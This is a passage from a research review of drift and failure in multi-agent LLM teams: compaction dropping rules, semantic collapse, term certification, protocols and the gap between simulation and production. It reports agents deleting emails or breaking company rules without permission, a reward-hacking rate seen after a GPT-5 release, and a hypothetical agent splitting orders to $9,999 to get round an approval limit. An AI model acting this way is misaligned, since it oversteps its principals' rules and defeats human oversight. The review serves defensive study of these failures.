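None of these studies tested whether drift falls when the receiving agent restates its task before starting. The nearest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who told the last agent to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6% on the same 64 handoffs. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged, so another agent reading them without that instruction could make the original mistake.

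Having the receiving agent restate the task could correct the message, but only if someone compares the restatement with the original. If the third worker tells the lead agent that it will keep orders under 10,000 euros where possible, the lead agent can notice that the approval rule is missing. The agent that wrote the weakened version will probably confirm the same restatement.

Developers should not rely on agents to ask for clarification on their own. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, GPT-4o working alone asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request. When the same model ran in teams that arranged travel or traded shares, at least one agent that could have asked guessed instead in every run. One team booked a trip to Springfield without checking which Springfield was meant.

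## How shared terms and memory shift over long runs

Agents that work together for weeks can lose meaning in different ways from a chain of handoffs that passes a message along once, because they keep reusing the same words, stored instructions and one another's earlier messages.

Suppose the four agents that bought the pumps now handle all of the company's purchasing. One worker starts calling a delivery date "confirmed" whenever it appears on a supplier's website, while the lead agent still uses the word to mean a written promise. The rule about orders over 10,000 euros disappears when an agent summarises its history to save space. Because the agents mostly read what other agents wrote, their suggestions for new suppliers keep repeating the same few ideas. Researchers have studied all three processes, but most of the evidence concerns the loss of stored instructions, and almost all of that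 comes from agents working alone.

### Rules that vanish from an agent's memory

When an agent's history nears the limit of its context window, the software usually has a model write a summary to replace the older messages. Developers call this compaction. The summary normally covers the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. The model can easily leave out a standing rule such as "ask before you order" because it fits none of these categories.

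Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with a single agent running on GPT-OSS-120B. They asked it to suggest emails to delete but added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't give it permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary had left out the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Repeating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam.

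Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, also used one agent per session, but tested seven models on nine rules. In one task, a company policy forbids emails to outside addresses, and a user later asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. When the full history, including the rule, was in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of sessions. Without any rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, so compaction undid roughly two-thirds of the rules' effect. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as Chen cut the summary's length limit from 300 words to 15.

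Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to refuse such disclosures anyway because of their training. The pump team's approval rule is vulnerable because no model would have learned it in training.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke a company rule, with 15 sessions per combination.

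| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser, not the agent. The first row shows that the agent matters too, but GLM-5.1 did well in the main test because it wrote better summaries. A developer who assigns summaries to a cheaper model could therefore make a careful agent break rules.

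Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, examined the stored text instead of the agent's actions. They compressed 20 sets of standing instructions that developers had written for agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the compaction prompt from Claude Code. Although the prompt included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word, only 53% of these rules survived one round of compression and 10% survived five. Before scoring the summaries, the researchers cut off any that exceeded the length limit, which may explain part of the loss.

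None of these three studies tested a team. In a team, each agent may compact its history at a different time, so two agents could work from different versions of the same rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that when a planning agent summarises its instructions before delegating work, the agents it delegates to don't receive whatever the summary lost. The closest case to a team is *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), in which a coding agent developed a project for a "user" played by another agent. The coding agent lost an earlier decision in its first compaction, and its behaviour changed as a result.

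### What repeated summaries do

Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule stays lost unless someone repeats it. In Chen's experiments, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. The figures from Zerhoudi and colleagues imply that each round after the first kept about 66% of the remaining rules. The loss slowed a little but had not levelled off by the fifth round.

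*KVMem* (2026) gives a simple reason why no summary can be completely safe. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Because a summary is shorter than the original, two different histories can have the same one:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

A model that summarizes an agent's history has to predict which details will matter later. Two purchasing histories, one with an approval rule and one without, could both produce the summary "compare prices and order the pumps". An agent that reads only the summary cannot tell which history it came from.

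Agents can sometimes detect when compaction has removed a fact, which allows them to look it up. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length. When asked about 20 of them, it answered 8 correctly and reported that the other 12 were missing.

In other cases, the summary changes the meaning of what it keeps. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes summaries that presented unfinished matters as settled or reopened an option the agent had already ruled out. For example, a purchasing agent has no reason to check a summary that lists a rejected supplier as still an option. The benchmark used only tasks that an agent could solve without compaction, but with the best summariser, the agent solved only 68.5% of them.

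How many instructions survive summarization also depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues planted instructions in long histories, many of which they had built by joining separate conversations. They report that summaries kept an average of 17% of the instructions, and that some methods kept almost none. Summaries by a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the data and prompt.

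Compaction appears to lose fewer constraints in real sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that people gave coding agents in 44 sessions, and about 81% survived compaction. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a feature requirement from the code it has written, but not an instruction to ask before changing a certain file. Similarly, a purchase order shows the price and delivery date, but not that a person must approve it.

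Compaction is still useful, and an agent with a full context window may have no alternative. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one set of data-analysis tasks by 6.4 points. For one group of weaker agents, though, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to store rules separately. Chen's version, constraint pinning, restores each rule word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero in the main test and added about 47 tokens. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in their ordinary history, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

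If the developer knows a rule in advance, the software can put it in the system message, the standing instructions that many frameworks exclude from compaction. Chen found that violations did not increase for rules placed there, but rose by 33 to 50 points when the same rules came from a user, a stored memory or a tool.

Rules that users mention along the way are harder to protect, because the software first has to recognise them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any constraint to a list, which the software attached to the summary. The list captured over 90% of the planted constraints. On two-option questions that tested whether a model would follow the constraints, accuracy rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

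A statement can act as a constraint without being phrased as a command. For example, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" forbids certain prescriptions. In tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini recognised such statements as constraints only 62% of the time. Recognition rose to 90% when the researchers asked instead whether removing the statement could make some action unsafe.

Their full method keeps constraints unchanged and compresses other material. They report that it preserved 96% of rules over five rounds, each with a 50% target, but only 80% when a single step cut the text to a tenth. Five successive halvings would leave about 3% of the text, less than the single step left, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. The method probably protects rules well when there is room for them, but the 96% may not apply to very heavy compression.

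Another approach is to avoid summarising summaries. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compresses only the work done since the last compaction and discards the older summary, so earlier information survives only through its influence on the agent's later work. That may be enough for a coding agent whose past decisions are visible in its code, but it would be a poor way to preserve an approval rule that the agent has not needed recently.

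Agents with long-term memory can also store an error permanently. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking every change for consistency before it enters the memory, but includes no experiment to show how well this works.

### When agents mainly read each other

A team of agents can preserve all its instructions and still end up with fewer ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk without a topic, task or assigned roles. The agents spoke in random order each round, and another model decided who should receive each message. They could read recent messages and retrieve older ones, but received no outside information. The main experiment used five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs of 1,000 rounds each.

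The researchers divided every run into blocks of ten rounds and calculated an embedding eₜ for each block t. From these they derived three measures:

- distance from the start = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)
- latest movement = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)
- difference between runs = 1 − the average cosine similarity of different runs at the same stage

They also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of texts contains relative to its size, and counted how many different words the agents had used so far.

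The agents kept adding new words, but the content stayed close to where it had started, at an average distance of only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell by 0.020 from the early to the late parts of the runs (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). Kong and colleagues use the term "semantic collapse" for this combination of a growing vocabulary and a narrowing range of meaning.

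A conversation could visit many different topics at the same distance from its start, so a constant distance does not by itself prove that ideas are narrowing. The decline in the Vendi score is more direct evidence, but it was small. The difference between the agents and people was larger. Reddit discussions, matched to the models' conversations by topic and length, were 0.140 further from their starting point and had a Vendi score 0.313 higher. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the agents' range was narrow than that it shrank a great deal over time. People on Reddit can draw on their own experience and outside news, whereas these agents had only their training and their earlier messages.

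Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, usually for 200 rounds. Some changed the setup by using new prompts, longer messages, more agents or a mixture of models, or by removing memory. Others changed the model itself, for example by making it less inclined to agree or training it to give more varied output. The researchers also inserted random text every 30 rounds. None of these interventions reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas.

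Making word choice more random had the most striking effect. Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for variety made separate runs less alike, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from some of the other interventions.

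A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in much the same way, so talking to other agents may not be the cause. In the teams' conversations, common words persisted while rare ones disappeared. The researchers also found that parts of Llama 3 8B that copy earlier sequences became somewhat more active over time. They suggest that each message makes familiar patterns more likely in the next.

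Some narrowing is desirable for the purchasing team, since it has to settle on one supplier. Narrowing would be a problem if the company asked the same agents every month for new ways to cut costs. Fresh search results or staff suggestions might help, but Kong and colleagues did not test either.

### Looking for drift while a team is running

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows, using synthetic labels for correct answers and agents modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. It reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% when teams drifted, and that the first signs of drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions.

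Rath's limitations section could mislead readers, because it says "Our data derives from enterprise applications in financial services" and refers to observation periods of up to 18 months. According to the method section, both the workflows and the observation periods were simulated. The numbers therefore follow from Rath's assumptions and don't estimate how often deployed agents drift.

The more useful part of the paper is its Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures, including whether an agent gives similar answers to similar requests, which tools it uses, how many messages a handoff takes and how often people have to step in. The index compares later behaviour with the first 20 interactions. It could serve as a checklist for monitoring, but a low score would not always indicate a fault, because the agents ought to change their behaviour if, for example, the company started buying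 from abroad.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, look for drift in the connection between messages. One of their measures, closure, asks whether the message that one part of a system returned is the one that the next part received. The other asks how much a message helps to predict the reply:

contribution = 1 − H(next | previous, message) ÷ H(next | previous)

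Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and "previous" is the replying side's own last message. The contribution would be 1 if the lead agent's instruction fully determined the worker's reply, and 0 if it made the reply no easier to predict. A fall over several weeks could suggest that a worker had stopped responding to its instructions.

Hafez and colleagues applied the measures to 2,171 conversations between people, 58 between a person and a model, and only 8 between models. When they replaced messages with others from the same conversation, the measured contribution fell by 87% to 92%, which shows that it depends on which message belongs with which reply. But none of the data contained a known case of drift, and closure held automatically because the logs stored only one copy of each message. The researchers say they have not yet tested the measures as a detector. Neither measure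 assesses meaning, so a team that faithfully passed on a weakened approval rule could still score well.

### Testing whether agents mean the same thing

A shared term can cause trouble even if each agent uses it consistently, because the agents may mean different things by it. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy agent that tells another agent to "flag high-risk cases". If the first agent means any case that raises concern and the second takes it to mean only severe ones, the second will miss cases the first wanted flagged, while both appear to follow the same policy. Such differences can arise when developers fine-tune the agents separately, give them different instructions or update only one of them.

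The researchers propose to test terms on examples instead of asking agents for definitions. For the word "confirmed", the procedure would work as follows:

1. The developer collects test events, such as past messages from suppliers, and gives each one a public identifier.
2. Both agents judge whether "confirmed" applies to each event. They can answer yes, no or neutral, and the software records every answer in a log that outsiders can check.
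3. The software counts the k events on which both agents took a side, and the c events among them on which one said yes and the other said no.
4. It calculates an upper bound u on the true rate of contradiction. The term passes if u is no higher than a chosen threshold τ and both agents took a side often enough.
5. For important decisions, the agents use only terms that have passed. They can still use other words for less important matters.
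6. The developer repeats the test at intervals with new events and withdraws any term that fails.
7. To restore a withdrawn term, the agents renegotiate it. The agent that has given more definite answers sets the meaning, the other adopts it, and both take the test again.

The upper bound allows for the limited number of test events:

u = [p + z² ÷ 2k + z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ k + z² ÷ 4k²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ k)

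where p = c ÷ k and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose the threshold is 5%. With one contradiction in 100 events, u is 4.4% and the term passes. With two, u is 5.9% and it fails. Even if the agents never contradict each other, they need at least 52 events to pass.

Schoenegger and colleagues state that if a term passes, its true rate of contradiction is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of error. This guarantee is slightly too strong. Two agents that contradicted each other on 5% of events would still get through 52 events without a contradiction 0.95⁵² = 6.9% of the time, which is more than the 5% that the guarantee allows. The bound also limits how often a bad term passes the test, not the share of bad terms among those that pass. If most of a team's terms were bad, that share could be much higher than 5%.

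The guarantee also excludes cases where one agent takes a side and the other stays neutral. In the simulations, a term could pass even if both agents took a side on only 10% of the events where at least one did.

### What certified terms achieve

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents that shared six words for colours. "Certified terms" in the table is the average number of words that passed.

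| Difference between the agents | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Certified terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| High | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

The reported reduction of 72% to 96% comes from the last two rows. In 95 of the 100 simulations with high difference, no term passed certification. The 96% therefore mostly reflects agents that had lost their shared vocabulary rather than agents that had learned to communicate better. Refusing to certify any terms is the right result here, but the agents would need another way to finish their work.

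In a separate simulation, the researchers changed the meaning of a term partway through. When the agents kept using the old list, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting brought disagreement back to about 2% but cut the average list from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Renegotiation raised the average to 4.0.

They then fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to moderate online content by different standards. Of six terms, "benign" and "sensitive" passed, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. A team of moderators would find it hard to do without the four that failed. Restricting the agents to the two that passed reduced disagreement by 51%, from 5.3% to 2.6%. The test used 50 events, so with two terms, 2.6% is only two or three disagreements.

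The method cannot certify whole sentences or rules. Two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk", and a word's meaning may change between subjects. The current version compares only two agents and assumes that they answer honestly. Agents that agree with each other may still understand a term differently from the company. For example, both might treat a date on a website as confirmed, pass the test and order pumps that arrive late.

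Despite these limits, the tests could be useful for a few words that important decisions depend on, such as "confirmed" and "approved". The developer could add a person's answers as a third set of verdicts and investigate every contradiction, even if the term passes.

### Why protocols do not check understanding

Agent protocols could include such checks. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 protocols and found that most specify how to deliver and format a message but give little guidance on how agents should establish what it means. The table shows the paper's ratings for five of them, based mainly on the official specifications.

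| Protocol | Delivery | Message format | Asking for clarification | Keeping shared context | Verifying meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent Communication Protocol (IBM) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Agora | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PXP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

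Anthropic developed MCP to connect agents to tools and data. A tool publishes a list of its functions and a schema that formally describes the inputs each function accepts. Software can then reject a request in the wrong form, but it can't detect a term used in a different sense. For example, a "delivery date" of 1 March passes whether the worker means dispatch or arrival.

The omission is partly deliberate. Protocols from the 1990s and early 2000s, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, attached formal meanings to messages. They relied on ontologies, which are hand-built descriptions of the concepts in a field and how they relate. These were hard to maintain and to combine with ordinary web services. The designers of MCP chose a simple standard that many kinds of software could adopt, and left the agents to interpret the messages.

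Developers then have to add their own checks through prompts and extra software. Yuan and colleagues warn that these checks are costly to maintain and make it harder to connect systems from different developers. For example, two companies might both use MCP correctly but have incompatible rules for what counts as an approved order.

A protocol that supports clarification still relies on agents to notice when they need it, and the teams that guessed which Springfield to book did not notice. For the purchasing team, a separate field for the arrival date would remove one ambiguity without any negotiation. The software could also require a link to the supplier's written promise before it accepts the status "confirmed", so the lead agent would not have to rely on how the worker uses the word.

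## Why results from simulations may not carry over to production

Most results so far come from benchmarks, games and simulated offices, where researchers control the conditions. Many of those conditions change in production, where agents serve real users or do real business. Purchasing agents that do well with simulated suppliers may therefore do better or worse with real ones.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides up this problem in a way borrowed from robotics, where engineers often train machines in simulators. A test can differ from production in what an agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds and what counts as success. For the purchasing team, a supplier's website might show an old price, or the checkout might require a tax number that the agent cannot supply. The supplier might sell its last pump while the agents are still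 comparing offers, or the company might dislike an order that a benchmark would mark as correct.

Few studies measure the gap directly, because that requires measuring the same behaviour before and after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it for chat models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took real conversations, with identifying details removed, between users and an existing model and had a new model write the next reply. Then they compared how often the new model misbehaved with the rate in real conversations after its release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

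Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

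The study tested mostly single replies in a chat and did not test agent teams. Forecasts for teams are probably less accurate because teams use more tools and take many more steps.

### Seven conditions that change

The table lists seven conditions that tests usually hold fixed, and how changes in those conditions should affect a team's opacity, cost and semantic drift.

| Change in production | Opacity | Cost | Drift | Basis |
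|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | Grows | Grows | Grows | Partly measured, mostly with single agents |
| Noisy, changing environment | Grows | Grows | Unclear | Success measured in a game, the rest inferred |
| New model versions | Grows | Either way | Grows | Inferred |
| Unfamiliar partners | Grows | Grows | Grows | Failed coordination measured in games, the rest inferred |
| Restarts | Grows | Grows | Either way | Lost state and repeated work measured, the rest inferred |
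| No gradable answer | Grows | Either way | Harder to notice | Inferred |
| Real consequences | Grows | Grows | May shrink | Inferred |

Run length is the difference between simulation and production with the best evidence. As a run gets longer, agents that share a history have more to read before each new message, and each time that history is compacted, they become more likely to lose the rules they were following. A longer trace also takes longer to search. Rath adds that teams could drift over time as agents become worse at reaching agreement or develop strategies that nobody intended. Both are still predictions, since they are based on simulated workflows.

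A benchmark normally uses one version of a model, whereas a provider may update a hosted model at any time. If an update changes how one purchasing agent uses "confirmed", the team's shared meaning of the word drifts. A developer who reruns an old failure after the update may get a different result, which makes the failure harder to explain. Test results can go out of date even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

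Benchmarks also need an answer that software can grade, and many use a language model to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes two resulting problems. Simulated users behave differently from people, for instance in how polite or wordy they are. Automatic grades can also differ from people's judgments of whether an agent completed the task and how well the conversation went. For example, a purchasing benchmark might check only the price and delivery date, while the manager also cares whether the supplier repairs the pumps it sells.

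Silent failures are harder to find without a grade. The lack of a grade could also raise or lower costs, because agents that cannot tell whether they have succeeded may keep working or stop too soon. The parallel teams that beat independent agents on long tasks relied on a program to score every attempt, so their advantage may shrink where no such program exists.

In production, mistakes have real consequences, so they do more harm and developers can't rerun a failure as freely. But events outside the team of agents can also correct its drift. For example, if the agents have come to treat delivery dates on websites as confirmed, the first late delivery gives people a reason to investigate.

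### Partners that another developer built

In most experiments, one research group sets up all the agents. In production, a purchasing agent may have to work with a supplier's agent it has never interacted with before. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether independently developed agents can cooperate when they can't agree on a method beforehand.

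In one of their nine main games, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall that blocks Bob's view, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and collect 1 point. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Bob can also decline to guess and collect half a point.

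Suppose Alice uses the light as a signal and Bob interprets it correctly with probability p. If he guesses, the expected score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so signalling is better only if p is above 0.75. Strangers have no reason to expect p to be that high, because "on" could mean either animal.

Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote programs that could play both roles, Alice and Bob. Hayler and colleagues then paired the Alice from one program with the Bob from another.

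| Where Alice and Bob come from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same program | 9.75 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 |
| Programs by different models, with a shared rule | 4.46 |

A developer who tested each program only with itself would have seen almost perfect coordination. Different programs did not coordinate reliably, even when the same model wrote both. Those by Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 together, while those by Claude Opus 4.5 scored −7.5. Each figure comes from only three pairings.

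The models often identified the safe option but rejected it because of its cost. In another version of the experiment, models chose their moves directly instead of writing programs. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that any signal would be arbitrary but still decided that "on" meant cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog.

Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time at high reasoning effort but never at low effort. At high effort, Grok 4.5 removed it 49% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%.

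The shared rule in the last row of the table was to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. It cut the share of games between different models that scored zero or less from 51% to 1%. But the rule can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players had time to develop a signal together. Without the rule, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, each playing with a copy of itself, averaged 96 and 83 points out of 100. With it, both averaged exactly 50 because they gave up points for certainty in every round.

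These games exaggerate the difficulty in one respect, since Alice could not tell Bob what the light meant. But conversation does not always solve the problem. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents the same maze with different squares hidden and let them talk for up to 50 turns. Almost all of the 32 models they tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

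In one conversation, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The maze started at (1, 1) and ended at (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so the second agent did not immediately notice the difference. In mixed pairs, the result depended heavily on which agent spoke first. Much of the gap closed when a stronger model wrote the opening messages before a weaker one took over, apparently because the stronger model defined its terms at the start.

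A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent could have the same trouble with a date such as 3/1, which means 3 January in some countries and 1 March in others. Each agent's messages would look correct on their own, so the log would be hard to interpret, and clearing up the confusion would take extra messages. I inferred these effects on opacity and efficiency, as neither study measured them.

### Noise and change during a run

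Many tests give agents accurate information and an environment that follows fixed rules. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) removed both advantages in a grid game for a single agent. The agent had to collect three keys and leave through a door, but could see only the 5-by-5 area around it.

The game misreported up to 20% of the squares, and up to 10% of moves failed at random. Conditions such as the weather could change every 25 steps, and the game moved the agent to another square every 50 steps. The agent's abilities changed every 100 steps; for example, its moves could become less reliable. Each model played 50 games on each size of grid.

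| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that success at ordinary tasks does not guarantee robustness. The low success rates fit that view, but the main test did not include the same games without disturbances, so it does not show how much the disturbances affected the rates. With 50 games, each rate has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points, which makes most of the rankings uncertain.

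The test provides even less evidence about changes to the agent itself. Successful runs by the four stronger models averaged between 23 and 85 steps, so most of them probably ended before step 100, when the agent's abilities first changed.

In separate games with only one disturbance at a time, some disturbances appeared to help. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with moderate noise than with none, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was moved every ten steps, possibly because being moved helped it explore. Each setting had only five games, so one extra win would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points.

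In a team, noise could also make failures harder to explain. If the third worker orders at an outdated price, the developer has to find out whether the website was wrong, the second worker misreported the price or the third worker misread the report. Checking the price again before ordering would reduce the risk but use more tokens.

### Restarts and lost state

A test usually runs from start to finish without interruption. Production systems often run in containers, which package a program with the other software it needs. Platforms such as Docker routinely stop, restart and replace containers, so anything important has to be stored elsewhere. A restart can interrupt an agent that has to keep track of a conversation for days or wait for a person's approval.

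Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, examined this mismatch in 433 open-source systems built with LangGraph, a framework for creating agents. From the code and deployment files, they found:

- Of 265 systems that needed to keep information between requests, 99 (37.4%) would lose it in a restart.
- In the same group, 110 (41.5%) would lose it when the platform replaced the container, as it does in an ordinary update.
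- Of 56 systems that pause for a person's input and that the researchers could assess, 23 (41.1%) would lose the paused run in a restart.
- Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 (88.5%) had no way to resume an interrupted run.

The researchers then ran 12 of the systems and caused seven kinds of event, such as a restart, a replacement or a sudden crash. Fourteen of the 16 failures they had predicted from the files occurred. The systems were also expected to pass other checks, and they passed all seven that gave a clear result.

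Some of the rates that Mastouri and colleagues report for the full set of systems could be too high. They call the rates lower bounds because they counted a problem only when the files established it, but two of the predicted failures never happened. The software that the system downloaded contained safeguards that the system's files did not show.

A shutdown can also cut off an agent in the middle of its work. LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds for running work to finish, but Docker by default kills a container 10 seconds after sending it a stop signal. The researchers could check this setting for eight systems, and all eight still used the 10-second default.

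Resuming the work can then cause an agent to repeat an action it has already taken. In one test, the researchers killed an agent after it had taken an action outside the system, and the agent repeated the action when they sent the request again. The third worker could likewise order the pumps twice if its container stopped after the checkout but before the software recorded the purchase. The usual protection is to give the order a unique number so that the receiving system can reject a second copy.

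When a conversation is lost, the evidence in it is lost too unless the developer keeps a separate trace, and repeating work costs money. If only one agent restarts, it may forget an approval rule that the other agents assume it remembers. A restart could also reduce drift by returning an agent to its original instructions and discarding a distorted summary. The study did not test either possibility or report on multi-agent systems separately. It also covered only public LangGraph projects, and a project with deployment files may not have real users.

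Developers often repair such problems only in part. Mastouri and colleagues found 122 repairs in public project histories and judged that 80 fully restored what the system needed. Of 13 repairs meant to let agents finish their work before a shutdown, 11 kept the 10-second limit.

### Testing a team in stages

Developers cannot reproduce all of production in advance, but they can limit how much harm an unexpected failure does. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, set out an approach for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. It applies to teams whose agents all belong to one organisation, and has four stages:

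1. **Simulation:** The agents work through simplified scenarios. The purchasing team might receive conflicting delivery dates from two imaginary suppliers.
2. **Sandbox:** The team uses realistic tools and data in isolation from the outside world, for example with a copy of the company's purchasing software that cannot send orders.
3. **Pilot:** The team does a small amount of real work with extra safeguards and closer supervision.
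4. **Full deployment:** The team does its normal work while the organisation watches for known failures and gives people a way to report new ones.

If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier stage, developers should find out why before they continue.

Reid and colleagues recommend combining several methods, because each is suited to answering a different question. In red teaming, for example, testers try to make a system fail, perhaps by withholding information from one agent or adding an agent that malfunctions.

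| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How errors spread and how the team reacts to changes in its set-up | How often failures will occur in a particular workplace |
| Observation of messages, actions and results | What the agents did and whether they completed the task | Why they did it, since their explanations may be inaccurate |
| Benchmarks | Whether an agent has a specific ability | Whether that ability leads to good results in the actual job |
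| Red teaming | Which serious failures are possible | How common they are in normal use |

They also advise comparing the team with a single agent, with people doing the same work and with its own earlier results. Otherwise a developer cannot tell whether a 5% failure rate is an improvement.

Short simulations can miss how agents adapt to each other, and simulations with few tools cannot show whether an agent would choose the right tool from many. In an invented example by Reid and colleagues, a stock-keeping agent's goal is to keep shelves full and a finance agent's goal is to save cash. When the finance agent starts to require approval for orders over $10,000, the stock-keeping agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999, which a test with a single purchase would not reveal.

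To allow for such gaps, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate p by a safety factor n:

estimated failure rate in deployment = n × p

If 2% of simulated orders fail and the factor is 5, the estimated failure rate in production is 10%. The factor should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy, but no formula is given for choosing it. OpenAI's forecasts offer a rough guide from a different setting. A factor of 5 would have covered most of their errors, but it would have raised the forecast for calculator hacking to only 8.5 per 100,000, when the real rate was 35.2.

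The formula also gives no useful estimate when a simulation finds no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. If none of 200 independent runs fails, the true failure rate in the simulation could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Multiplying this limit by the factor of 5 gives 7.5%. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately stressing the team instead of repeating normal runs.

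Reid and colleagues warn that pilots can also mislead, because the extra supervision may hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. For example, a manager who reads every order during the pilot will stop any unapproved ones, even if the agents keep losing the approval rule. The company would have to record each correction the manager makes to find out how the agents would do with less supervision. Reid and colleagues recommend the staged approach but illustrate it with invented cases, so nobody has yet measured how many failures it would prevent.

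### How simulations can exaggerate the risk

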